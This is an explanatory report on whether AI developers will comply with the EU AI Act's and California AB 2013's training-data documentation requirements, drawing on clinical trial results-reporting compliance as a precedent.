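# Will AI developers comply with laws that require them to document training?

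## What the documentation laws require and what counts as compliance

Training documentation records which data a developer used to make an AI model, where the data came from, how much computation the training took and how the developer tested the result. For most of the field's history, developers chose how much of this to write down and how much to publish. Two laws have changed that. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task, such as large language models) to keep technical files on them and publish a summary of the training data. California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required a similar public disclosure since 1 January 2026.

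A legal duty to publish documentation does not guarantee that developers will publish it. OpenAI released its GPT-5 models on 7 August 2025, five days after the European duty began, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece critical of the companies, reported that in December both had published only very brief descriptions of their training data. A year later, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, run by researchers in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack a required one. Such gaps can last. US law requires the organisations responsible for many clinical trials to report their results, and for years a large share of them did not.

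How far developers comply depends partly on what one counts as complying, and for that the legal texts matter in some detail.

### The four duties in Article 53

The European duties fall on the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". This is the company or body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows the text as it stood in July 2026.

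The developer must write technical documentation covering the model's training and testing process and its evaluation results, and keep it up to date. The documentation is not public, but the developer must give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Act's annexes list the minimum contents. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the list applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so two lawful files can differ a good deal in depth.

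The developer must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for recognising and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" training summary using the AI Office's template.

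The EU AI Act requires developers to publish only the summary of their training content. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) expect developers to meet most of the Act's requirements through internal and confidential documents.

A developer that releases a model under a free licence, with its weights (the numbers that training produces) and architecture public, does not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps).

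The law's lower boundary is less strict. Under the guidelines explained in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on scope, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train a model with a billion parameters. A model above that threshold may not count if its abilities are too narrow, and a model below it may still count. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and then it has to document only its changes.

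These rules determine which models require documentation, and nobody can calculate a compliance rate without a full list of those models. Outsiders cannot compile that list with certainty, because whether a model is covered usually depends on how much computation was used to train it, and that figure is in the confidential file.

### What the training summary must contain

The European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish these summaries began. The template has three parts: general information, a list of data sources, and data processing.

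The general part identifies the developer and the model, any earlier model it derives from, and the model's EU release date. The developer then ticks the kinds of data used and one of three size bands for each. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the middle band spans a factor of ten thousand. The boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The developer also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the latest month in which it collected data.

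Most of the form covers data sources, and the detail required varies by source. For public datasets, meaning collections that a third party compiled and anyone can download free, the developer must name and link every "large" one. A dataset is large if, after filtering, it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. A developer that used 5 trillion tokens of public text must name every collection that contributed more than 150 billion. A developer therefore never has to name more than 33 datasets for one kind of data, and one that blended fifty text collections of equal size would have to name none, though it would still owe a general description of them. The template forbids splitting a dataset to get under the 3% threshold.

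The requirements are lighter for private data, to protect trade secrets. A developer that has licensed works from rightsholders ticks "yes" and marks the kind of data, but need not name the other party. Developers list other private datasets only if their use is already publicly known, and otherwise describe them in general terms.

If a developer crawled data from the web, or had others do so on its behalf, the template requires it to give the crawlers' names and purposes, how they behaved towards paywalls and opt-out signals, the period of collection and a comprehensive description of the sites. The developer must also rank the domains by how much content it took from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For a crawl that gathered training text from 400,000 domains, a large developer would therefore list 40,000 and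 a start-up 1,000. This list is the best indication in the template of whether a model was trained on a particular website. Ready-made web data, such as a snapshot of the public archive Common Crawl, counts as a public dataset, for which the developer gives the dataset's name and doesn't have to list domains.

The developer discloses less about the remaining sources. For user data, it ticks yes or no for whether it trained on people's interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other products. If so, it describes the products. For synthetic data, which here means the output of other AI models used for training, the developer names the models if they are on the market and otherwise describes them. A last field covers all other data, such as digitised books or examples that paid workers wrote.

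The processing part covers what the developer did to respect copyright opt-outs and to keep illegal content out of the data.

The template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of their sources or list individual works. A developer can fill in every field truthfully without revealing whether it trained on a particular book. The Commission deliberately chose this balance between rightsholders' interests and trade secrets, so leaving out a particular work is not a breach. For domains that the template does not require developers to list, the Commission only recommends that they answer rightsholders who ask.

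Under the notice, the developer must report "in good faith and in an accurate and comprehensive manner", and must publish the summary on its website and on every public channel through which it distributes the model. If it keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material.

### Three dates

For a model released in the EU since 2 August 2025, the summary is due by the day of release. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, and if they cannot reconstruct some of the information, they must say so in the summary and justify the gap. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

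So for a year the duties applied, but the Commission could not penalize anyone for ignoring them. It also promised that, during that year, it would treat companies that had signed its Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Strictly read, that promise did not apply to the training summary, because the Code does not cover it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template states that the Code is voluntary and addresses other obligations, while the template is mandatory.

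The dates also remove some apparent offenders. A model from July 2025 that had no summary in December 2026 was not late.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that do not sign must still produce the same documents and show the Commission by other means that they are adequate.

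For documentation, the useful part of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) is a form that covers everything the Act requires in the technical documentation and in the information for companies that build on the model. Checkboxes beside each item show whether the AI Office, national authorities and those companies may see it.

The form is far more precise than the public summary. Developers report training computation to two significant figures for the AI Office and to the nearest power of ten for national authorities, while companies building on the model do not get the number. Energy use is reported in megawatt-hours. Other fields cover how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned its data and checked it for bias, with suggested lengths of a few hundred words. Where the public summary has a ticked box for "more than 10 trillion tokens", the form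 has a figure such as 1.5 × 10^13. The AI Office could therefore compare the two documents, which outsiders cannot do.

Signatories also commit to keeping old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release, checking the documents for quality, publishing a contact address for requests, and answering companies' requests for more information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The AI Office may request only the items it strictly needs for a stated purpose. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

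### California's AB 2013

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) covers anyone, including public bodies, who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" a generative AI system or service for use by the public, free or paid. It has no computation threshold. A substantial modification is any update, including fine-tuning, that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. A small firm that fine-tunes an open model and offers it to Californians may therefore have to make a disclosure in California but not under the AI Act.

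The developer must post documentation of the training data on its own website, including a "high-level summary" that covers twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers;
- the types of data points;
- whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
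- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information;
- whether they include aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
- the period of collection, and whether collection continues;
- the dates on which the developer first used the datasets;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Half of the items that California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose begin with "whether", and a developer could answer most of those in one word. The law provides no template, and *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that it doesn't define "high-level". The law also covers data used for testing and validation, which the European summary does not.

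The first disclosures were due on 1 January 2026, and developers must also post one before each later release or substantial modification. The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, so for a 2023 model still on offer, the California disclosure was due more than a year and a half before the European one. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems whose sole purpose is flying aircraft in US airspace, and systems built for national security or defence that are available only to a federal body. xAI has challenged the law in court, but the disclosure requirement was still in effect at the end of November 2026, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

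### Four levels of compliance

Compliance involves four separate questions: whether the developer published a document, whether it did so on time, whether the document is complete, and whether it is accurate. EU law requires publication by the day of release, and California law requires it before release. A document is complete if every required field contains the kind of information the law demands, and accurate if the information it contains is true. A summary can be accurate with half its fields blank, or complete but false. Blankvoort and colleagues also grade summaries separately for "completeness" and "correctness".

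Heron is a hypothetical language model that a large developer releases in the EU on 1 March 2026. The summary is due that day, but the developer posts it on 20 May, 80 days late. Heron's crawler drew on 400,000 domains, so the summary should list 40,000 of them, but the developer has written only "a broad range of publicly accessible websites". Under user data it has ticked "no", although it trained Heron on a year of customers' chats. The rest of the summary is complete and accurate.

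A survey that records only whether a summary exists would count Heron as compliant. A survey that checked dates would not, and a reader who compared the summary with the template would find the missing list. None of these checks would catch the false tick, though it may be the fault that matters most to Heron's customers. The four levels therefore need separate counts, since a single rate could show Heron's developer as compliant or noncompliant depending on which level it measured.

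### What outsiders can observe

Each level is harder to check from outside than the one before. Anyone can look for a summary, but the AI Accountability Lab calls finding the documents the largest challenge in its work, because developers follow no consistent practice in providing them. A summary that researchers failed to find may still exist. Outsiders can check the timing against the release date only if someone noticed when the page went up or an archive kept a copy.

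Outsiders can only partly check whether a disclosure is complete. A blank field is obvious, but a list that is too short can look complete. If Heron's developer had listed 5,000 domains when it was required to list 40,000, the field would have looked properly filled, because only the developer knows how many domains it crawled. Outsiders have almost no way to check whether a disclosure is accurate. They can sometimes catch a falsehood through a leak, a lawsuit or a contradiction with something else the company has published, but the evidence that would settle the matter is on the developer's own machines.

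The public cannot see whether developers meet even the lowest level of compliance with the other European duties. Companies that build on a model can judge the information they receive. Website owners can see from their server logs whether a crawler obeyed an opt-out, which is evidence about the developer's copyright policy even when the policy is private. But no one outside the company can tell whether the technical documentation exists, or how good it is, until the AI Office requests it.

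## Three forecasts of how developers will respond

Observers disagree about how developers will respond to duties that outsiders can only partly check. Some expect neglect, with developers publishing late or not at all while the penalty is distant. Others expect paper compliance, with developers publishing documents that reveal very little. European officials and the developers themselves say that real compliance will come with enforcement or has already come.

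### Neglect

In December 2025 Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, suggested that the big developers were playing "a game of chicken", each waiting for another to publish the first full summary. The first developer to list the websites it had crawled would give rightsholders evidence to use in court before its competitors had disclosed anything. The Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, so even a company that intended to comply eventually had a reason to wait a year.

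The following March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summary that followed the template. They presumed that the companies were exploiting the year without fines, which they called a "legal gray area". Their best evidence was that Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open-source AI, and the Swiss AI Initiative, a research project, had both published adequate summaries. They argued that well-funded labs could do what these small teams had done.

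That nearly rules out inability as an excuse. It is weaker evidence of a strategy, because both groups build their models in the open and had little to fear from publishing what they knew. A company with confidential licences and pending lawsuits has more to check before it publishes and more to lose by publishing.

Neglect could also continue past August 2026 if penalties remained a distant prospect. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) warned that developers might present a new "4.5" or "3.1" release as an update to an older model and so claim the 2027 deadline. Blankvoort and colleagues thought the AI Office might prioritize other parts of the Act, such as the rules on prohibited and high-risk systems. Politics could also cause delay, since strict enforcement would hit American companies, and Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training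 data* warned that it could worsen transatlantic tension. The procedure also takes time. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a formal request for information receives a second one before it risks a fine for not answering.

Part of this forecast has already been tested. Researchers had found five summaries by 12 January 2026 and 39 by 7 August, just after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Such a rise would be expected if developers had been waiting until the penalty was near. It counts against the stronger claim that they would keep ignoring the law.

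### Paper compliance

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which found those 39 summaries, accused most developers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. For example, no developer had named a single site in the required list of crawled domains.

California's looser law produced a similar result. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions, close to the statute's phrase "high-level summary". They left out details of particular datasets that companies regard as commercially sensitive.

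A developer has a reason to publish an empty document rather than none. Anyone can notice a missing summary, but to challenge a vague one, the regulator has to argue about how much detail is enough. Open Future gave an example of an answer that would technically satisfy the field on illegal content: "We implemented appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms." Blankvoort and colleagues use the word "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, for this kind of conduct, where it is hard to say whether a company has broken the rule or only defeated its purpose.

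Developers also have strong reasons to withhold details of their training, and the risk of lawsuits is probably the strongest. A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows how much withholding them can help a developer. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU court whether training a model on press articles infringes the publisher's rights. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges that the training questions were inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Gemini had been trained on the publisher's articles. He accepted the questions about the chatbot's answers, since it had presumably used the articles to produce them.

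Advocate General Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court. It also had a second ground, that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publisher might have failed on training even with proof. Still, a defence lawyer who read the opinion would be unlikely to advise a client to publish a ranked list of the sites it had crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, and the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.

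Competition is the other usual explanation for secrecy. Blankvoort and colleagues write that developers disclosed more before the AI race gave them reasons to disclose less, both to stay ahead and to avoid liability. Open Future doubts that rivals would learn much from complete summaries, because it thinks all the large developers train on roughly the same public data. The summaries would then list nearly identical domains and reveal no trade secrets. If that is right, developers have less competitive reason for secrecy and more legal reason, because the same publishers would find their sites on every developer's list.

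This forecast's weak point is that its evidence comes from developers' first summaries, written before any regulator had pointed out what was wrong with them. A cautious or confused first draft can look much like a cynical one.

### Real compliance

The optimistic case starts from the fact that the law demands little, and of few companies. The template is six pages long when blank. When the Commission adopted it, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called it an "easy-to-use document" that would help developers comply, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), an announcement on the site of Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. In late August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they were meeting EU copyright rules, Euractiv reported. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published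 the form or had not answered earlier informal questions. A regulator can follow that many companies individually, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to more than 2,200 trial sponsors and investigators in March 2026 about missing results.

The companies also have a lot to lose. The Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a developer with €30 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine is €900 million. AFP reported that the EU insists the threat of fines and bans makes the law powerful enough (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026).

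Lawyers who work with developers describe compliance mainly as a matter of preparation. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the AI Office's approach before August "very cooperative" and says the Office now expects companies to have used that time to draft their documents. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents AI developers in the EU and sells help with compliance, so the firm has some interest in clients taking the law seriously.

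The developers' own statements point the same way. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) said the company was "committed to complying with the Act". OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page now links to its training summaries and cites Article 53(1)(d) as the reason for them. Such promises predict little by themselves, since a year after the 2024 promise OpenAI released GPT-5 with only a brief description of its training data. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, promised to "keep strengthening our compliance approach" and discussed safety testing, watermarks and cybersecurity, but not training data.

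Signing the Code of Practice is not much of a guide either, since it is no sign of greater openness about training data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the openness of 39 models. On training data, models from companies that had signed the Code averaged 45.1%, against 51.2% for the rest. This doesn't mean that signing makes companies secretive, because the non-signatories probably include more companies that release their models' weights, which forces them to document more.

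On the optimistic view, most failures so far come from confusion or poor process, and the rule on crawled domains is confusing. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about its scope soon after the template came out. Developers must compile the list of the top 10% of crawled domains "in a representative manner across all modalities" (text, images, audio and video), but Open Future pointed out that the template does not specify whether to measure size in bytes, tokens or something else.

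Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, had been trained on images from 20,000 sites in addition to text from 400,000 other domains. A single list of the top 10% would have 42,000 entries. Ranked by file size, it might include nearly all the image sites, since pictures take up far more space than text. Ranked by number of pages, it might include hardly any. Separate lists would have 40,000 text sites and 2,000 image sites. An honest compliance team could choose any of these methods, but it could not honestly leave the field blank, as most developers in effect do in their summaries.

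The argument from poor process comes from clinical trials. Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who deal with the FDA, say in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* that missing trial results are usually due to missed deadlines, staff turnover, unclear responsibility or a sponsor that no longer exists. The FDA's commissioner has suggested that some sponsors deliberately withhold unfavourable results, which Wicks and Clissold accept only for a limited number of cases. Their experience may be skewed towards organisations that hire lawyers to put things right.

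Some gaps in AI developers' disclosures look like poor process. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be odd if it were set on hiding its data. But the AI Accountability Lab suggests that if Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may believe that one summary legally covers both.

### Does the template require too much or too little?

The forecasts reflect a dispute about whether fuller disclosure would be worth having. Developers have long treated their data as a trade secret, and Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described it as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, argues that copyright still protects creators against what a model produces, so the training stage is "not the only, nor necessarily the most effective"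 place to protect them. Biga sees a trade-off between easier access to data and direct benefits for the people who own it.

This has some merit, but Biga also wants creators to be able to opt out of training under clear rules. Creators who opt out need some disclosure about training data to check whether the developer respected their choice.

Fuller disclosure could also help attackers plant false or malicious material in a future model, as a ranked list of domains would show them which sites to tamper with. This matters less if Open Future is right that developers all use the same large sites, because attackers could then already guess most of the list. Cost seems the weakest objection to the summary as it stands, since small teams have completed it, but it would be a stronger objection to a list of every individual work.

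Creators, by contrast, complain that developers have to disclose too little. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* objected that developers have to reveal only the top 10% of scraped domains and can invoke trade secrets for the rest. Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' association said that the AI Office was giving authors "stones instead of bread". Open Future and Mozilla had proposed separate lists for each kind of data, covering the top 5% or 100,000 domains, and exact dataset sizes instead of broad ranges.

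The legal affairs committee's text in the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) goes much further. It favours an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, and holds that naming the content used reveals no trade secret. It also proposes that where a developer has not met its transparency duties, courts should presume that it used the work in question unless it can prove otherwise. In a case like the Hungarian one, Google would then have to prove that it had not used the work, and would be more likely to lose if it disclosed nothing. Parliament voted for new protections on 10 March 2026, as Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reported, but such a resolution does not bind the Commission.

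This objection from creators applies to the Act as much as to the template. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*, a law firm's guide, notes that the Act's preamble calls for a "generally comprehensive" summary and does not require developers to specify each copyrighted work. More disclosure also may not help. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by a group of mostly Stanford researchers, compares disclosure rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have given too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

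The two complaints cannot both be wholly right. If the template reveals too little to help anyone, developers lose almost nothing by completing it. Their reluctance to fill in the domain list suggests they think the list would be useful to somebody.

### Where the forecasts part

The forecasts give different answers to four questions.

| Question | Neglect | Paper compliance | Real compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
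| Does the clinical trial record carry over to AI? | Yes. Many documents stay missing or late for years. | In part. Publication rises under pressure, but the count hides how little the documents contain. | No. Developers are few and closely watched, and they publish much sooner than trial sponsors did. |
| Will the Commission use its penalties? | Rarely, and developers that ignore its letters suffer nothing. | Only against developers with no document at all. | It seldom needs to, because developers correct their documents when it writes to them. |
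| Can anyone detect faults? | Outsiders find many missing documents, but finding them changes little. | Missing documents are easy to detect. Vague or false answers mostly escape. | Yes. The AI Office can check a summary against the confidential file, and insiders can report. |
| Will published documents be informative? | A few will, mostly from small, open developers. | No. Domain lists stay blank even under enforcement. | Mostly. Developers fill the gaps within a revision or two. |

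Some outcomes would fit more than one forecast. We would expect the Commission never to fine anyone under either neglect or real compliance, so telling them apart depends on what companies did after they received its letters in August 2026. If a company still has no summary in late 2027, that is evidence of neglect. A growing number of summaries is evidence against neglect, but it doesn't distinguish paper compliance from real compliance.

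The domain list is a better test of that, because the developer has the data and any reader can see whether the list is there. If the large developers still leave it out at the end of 2027, more than a year into enforcement, the optimists will have been wrong about them. If the lists appear, and website owners find the sites they would expect from their own server logs, the forecast of paper compliance will have been too pessimistic.

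## How many clinical trials reported their results

The forecast that AI developers will neglect their documentation duties has a precedent in the US duty to report clinical trial results, which dates from 2007. For more than a decade, researchers have counted how many trials meet that duty. They can measure compliance better than anyone yet can for AI training summaries, because one public registry lists both the trials and their results. The registry gives them a nearly full list of the trials that must report. Their counts cover the two lowest levels of compliance, publication and timing.

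Missing results do harm because doctors choose treatments based on the trials they can find. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) examined 101 trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs from before the law applied. Journals published all 72 trials with positive results, and none of those articles were misleading. Of the other 29 trials, ten were never published in a journal and seven were published with a misleading interpretation. A doctor who had read every article would have found 91 trials, only 12 of which openly reported a disappointing result, when 29 of the 101 trials had actually been disappointing.

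### What US law requires

Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires a trial's sponsor (the company, university or other body responsible for it) to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry that the National Library of Medicine runs. The results are tables showing how many people took part and dropped out, their characteristics at the start, how they fared on the outcomes the trial set out to measure, and what harm they suffered. The sponsor must post them whether or not the treatment worked.

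Publishing a trial's results in a journal does not meet the legal duty to report them, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. The institute, part of the University of Oxford, runs the TrialsTracker, a website that lists every overdue trial its researchers can identify.

The law covers only "applicable" trials. These give participants a treatment instead of merely observing them, and they test a drug, biological product or medical device that the FDA regulates. They also have a US connection, such as an American hospital that enrols patients. The law excludes feasibility studies of devices and phase 1 trials, which are small, early tests of a drug's safety. It covers phase 2 trials (which look for signs that a drug works), phase 3 trials (the large ones on which approval usually depends) and phase 4 trials (after approval). It probably doesn't cover trials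 of surgical techniques or talking therapies.

*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) gives an FDA estimate that fewer than 15% of the studies started between January 2017 and January 2023 had to report results. A registry entry with no results is therefore usually lawful.

Results are due one year after the "primary completion date", the day researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. If researchers testing a blood-pressure drug took the last main reading on 10 March 2024, the sponsor had until 10 March 2025 to report results, even if doctors kept following the patients for years. The National Library of Medicine says a sponsor can postpone the deadline if the FDA has not approved the product for any use and the sponsor plans to keep developing it. The Bennett Institute allows two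 extra years for such trials.

For the law's first decade, people disagreed about which trials it covered. A federal rule that took effect on 18 January 2017 settled most of these disagreements by tying the criteria to particular fields in the registry. According to eCFR's *For which applicable clinical trials must clinical trial results information be submitted?*, sponsors must report results for an unapproved product only if the trial's primary completion date is on or after that day. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018, and sponsors that missed the deadline risked fines of more than $10,000 a day.

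### Counts before the rule

Prayle, Hurley and Smyth (2012), in *Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, searched the registry in January 2011 and found 5,642 trials that had US sites and finished during 2009, so each had had at least a year to report. They used an FDA database to pick out trials of phase 2 or later that tested a drug already on the US market, for which the duty to report was clearest. Of these 738 trials, 163 (22%) had posted results within a year, compared with 10% of 727 trials that did not have to report.

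In *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Anderson, Chiswell, Peterson and colleagues (2015) used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and were "highly likely" to fall under the law requiring sponsors to report results. Sponsors posted results within 12 months of the trial's end for 13.4% of them, and by September 2013 for 38.3%.

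This figure is worse than the 2012 one, but the algorithm included many trials that had no duty to report. From a sample, Anderson and colleagues estimated that this was true of 45% of the industry-funded trials, compared with 6% of those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, and 9% of those with other government or academic funding. Industry had funded about two-thirds of all the trials, so roughly a third of the 13,327 should have been left out of the denominator.

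The most favorable assumption for sponsors is that none of those trials had reported within the year. Excluding them then raises the on-time rate to about 20%. If the sample was representative, sponsors therefore missed the deadline for at least about four in five applicable trials.

### Counts since the rule

The 2017 rule allowed a clearer test of compliance. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, started with the 316,342 trials on the registry on 16 September 2019. They removed 294,817 that did not meet the rule's criteria, 16,650 whose results were not yet due and 666 whose sponsors held certificates of delay, leaving 4,209. They excluded trials for which only a confidential field could show whether the law applied, to avoid wrongly accusing sponsors.

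Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (40.9%), late for 964 (22.9%), and not at all for 1,523 (36.2%). The median time from completion to posting was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline, so about one trial in eleven missed the deadline by less than two months.

NIH leaders had said that the rule would bring "rapid increases" in reporting (University of Oxford, 2020). DeVito and colleagues tracked the share of trials reported on time each month from March 2018 and found that it had been flat since July 2018, though it was at least double the share in 2008–2012.

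Three years later, the on-time reporting rate had hardly changed. Long and Fox's conference poster, *Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007 on Clinical Trial Reporting Compliance*, uses TrialsTracker data and covers 13,914 trials whose results were due by September 2022. Sponsors had reported results for 41.5% of them on time and 73.5% at some point. The poster's yearly on-time rates are slightly lower and also changed little, at 38.0% in 2018, 40.9% in 2021 and 37.5% in 2022.

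About 9,700 trials came due between the two counts, and sponsors reported roughly 42% of those on time. Over the same period, the share with results reported at any time rose by almost ten percentage points. Some of that rise would have happened without any change in sponsors' behaviour, because the older trials had three more years in which to report late.

*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) says that by April 2025 the TrialsTracker showed results for 20,039 of 25,691 trials, or 78%. The paper describes this as the share that reported within a year. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the tracker's researchers count late results as reported, and the on-time rate is very unlikely to have risen from 41.5% to 78% in under three years. The institute still updates the tracker, and its front page,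 *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, says that the FDA does not publicly track compliance.

That spring, the FDA (2026) reported that an internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to fall under the law and were past their deadline. A year earlier, the TrialsTracker had shown 22% without results. The difference is hard to explain because the FDA did not say how many trials its percentage was based on, but the tracker leaves out doubtful cases, which may make sponsors' reporting look better than it is. The FDA's reminders in March 2026 concerned just over 3,000 trials, while the tracker had shown 5,652 without results eleven months earlier.

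| Source | Trials in the denominator | Results within a year | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prayle and colleagues | 738 trials of approved drugs that ended in 2009 | 22% | not counted |
| Anderson and colleagues | 13,327 trials that ended in 2008–2012, about a third of them probably exempt | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues | 4,209 trials due by September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
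| Long and Fox | 13,914 trials due by September 2022 | 41.5% | 73.5% |
| TrialsTracker, in Malički and colleagues | 25,691 trials due by April 2025 | not given | 78.0% |
| FDA | Trials highly likely to be covered and past their deadline, 2026 | not given | 70.4% |

Sponsors with poor reporting records are improving slowly. The campaign group UAEM wrote to 39 of them, and its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026.

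### Late or never, and out of how many

Much of the spread in these figures comes from how they are calculated. A hypothetical university hospital finished 100 trials in 2022. The law covers 60 of them but not the other 40, which are phase 1 trials and studies of talking therapies. By the end of 2026, the hospital has posted results on time for 24 of the covered trials, late for 18, and not at all for the other 18. It has also voluntarily posted results for four of the trials the law doesn't cover.

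A journalist, a regulator and a patient group can each count the hospital's results correctly and get a different rate. The journalist looks up all 100 trials, finds results for 46, and writes that the hospital reports 46% of its research. The regulator checks how often the hospital met its legal deadline and gets 24 out of 60, or 40%. The patient group checks how many of the legally required results are available, late or not, and gets 42 out of 60, or 70%.

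It is also easy to accidentally leave out the trials that never reported. Dividing the hospital's 24 on-time reports by the 42 covered trials that reported gives 57%, but this leaves out the 18 that never did. In Long and Fox's table, the 56.5% beside the on-time trials is likewise a share of the trials that reported. On-time trials were 41.5% of all trials due.

*Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (Kendall, Rechberger and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem, because it excluded every trial without results. It reported that, of 255 trials on an aggressive brain cancer, 13% had posted results within 12 months and 82.7% within five years. These figures describe only sponsors that eventually reported. The study also used the 2015 algorithm and did not account for approved delays, so some of the trials it counted as late may not have broken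 any rule.

Reporting rates can depend heavily on which trials are counted. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Šaler, Viđak and Puljak, 2024) examined trials of a family of diabetes drugs. Of 811 trials that had reached their primary completion date, 35% had posted results. The law covered only 124 of the trials, and 88.7% of those had posted results.

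The California study by Malički and colleagues looked at 1,091 trials with links to seven universities, all completed between 2014 and 2017, and found results on the registry for 46%. The law covered only 92 of the trials, and the universities themselves were overdue on two, so the 46% doesn't measure compliance with the law. The researchers argue that the ethical duty to report applies to every trial.

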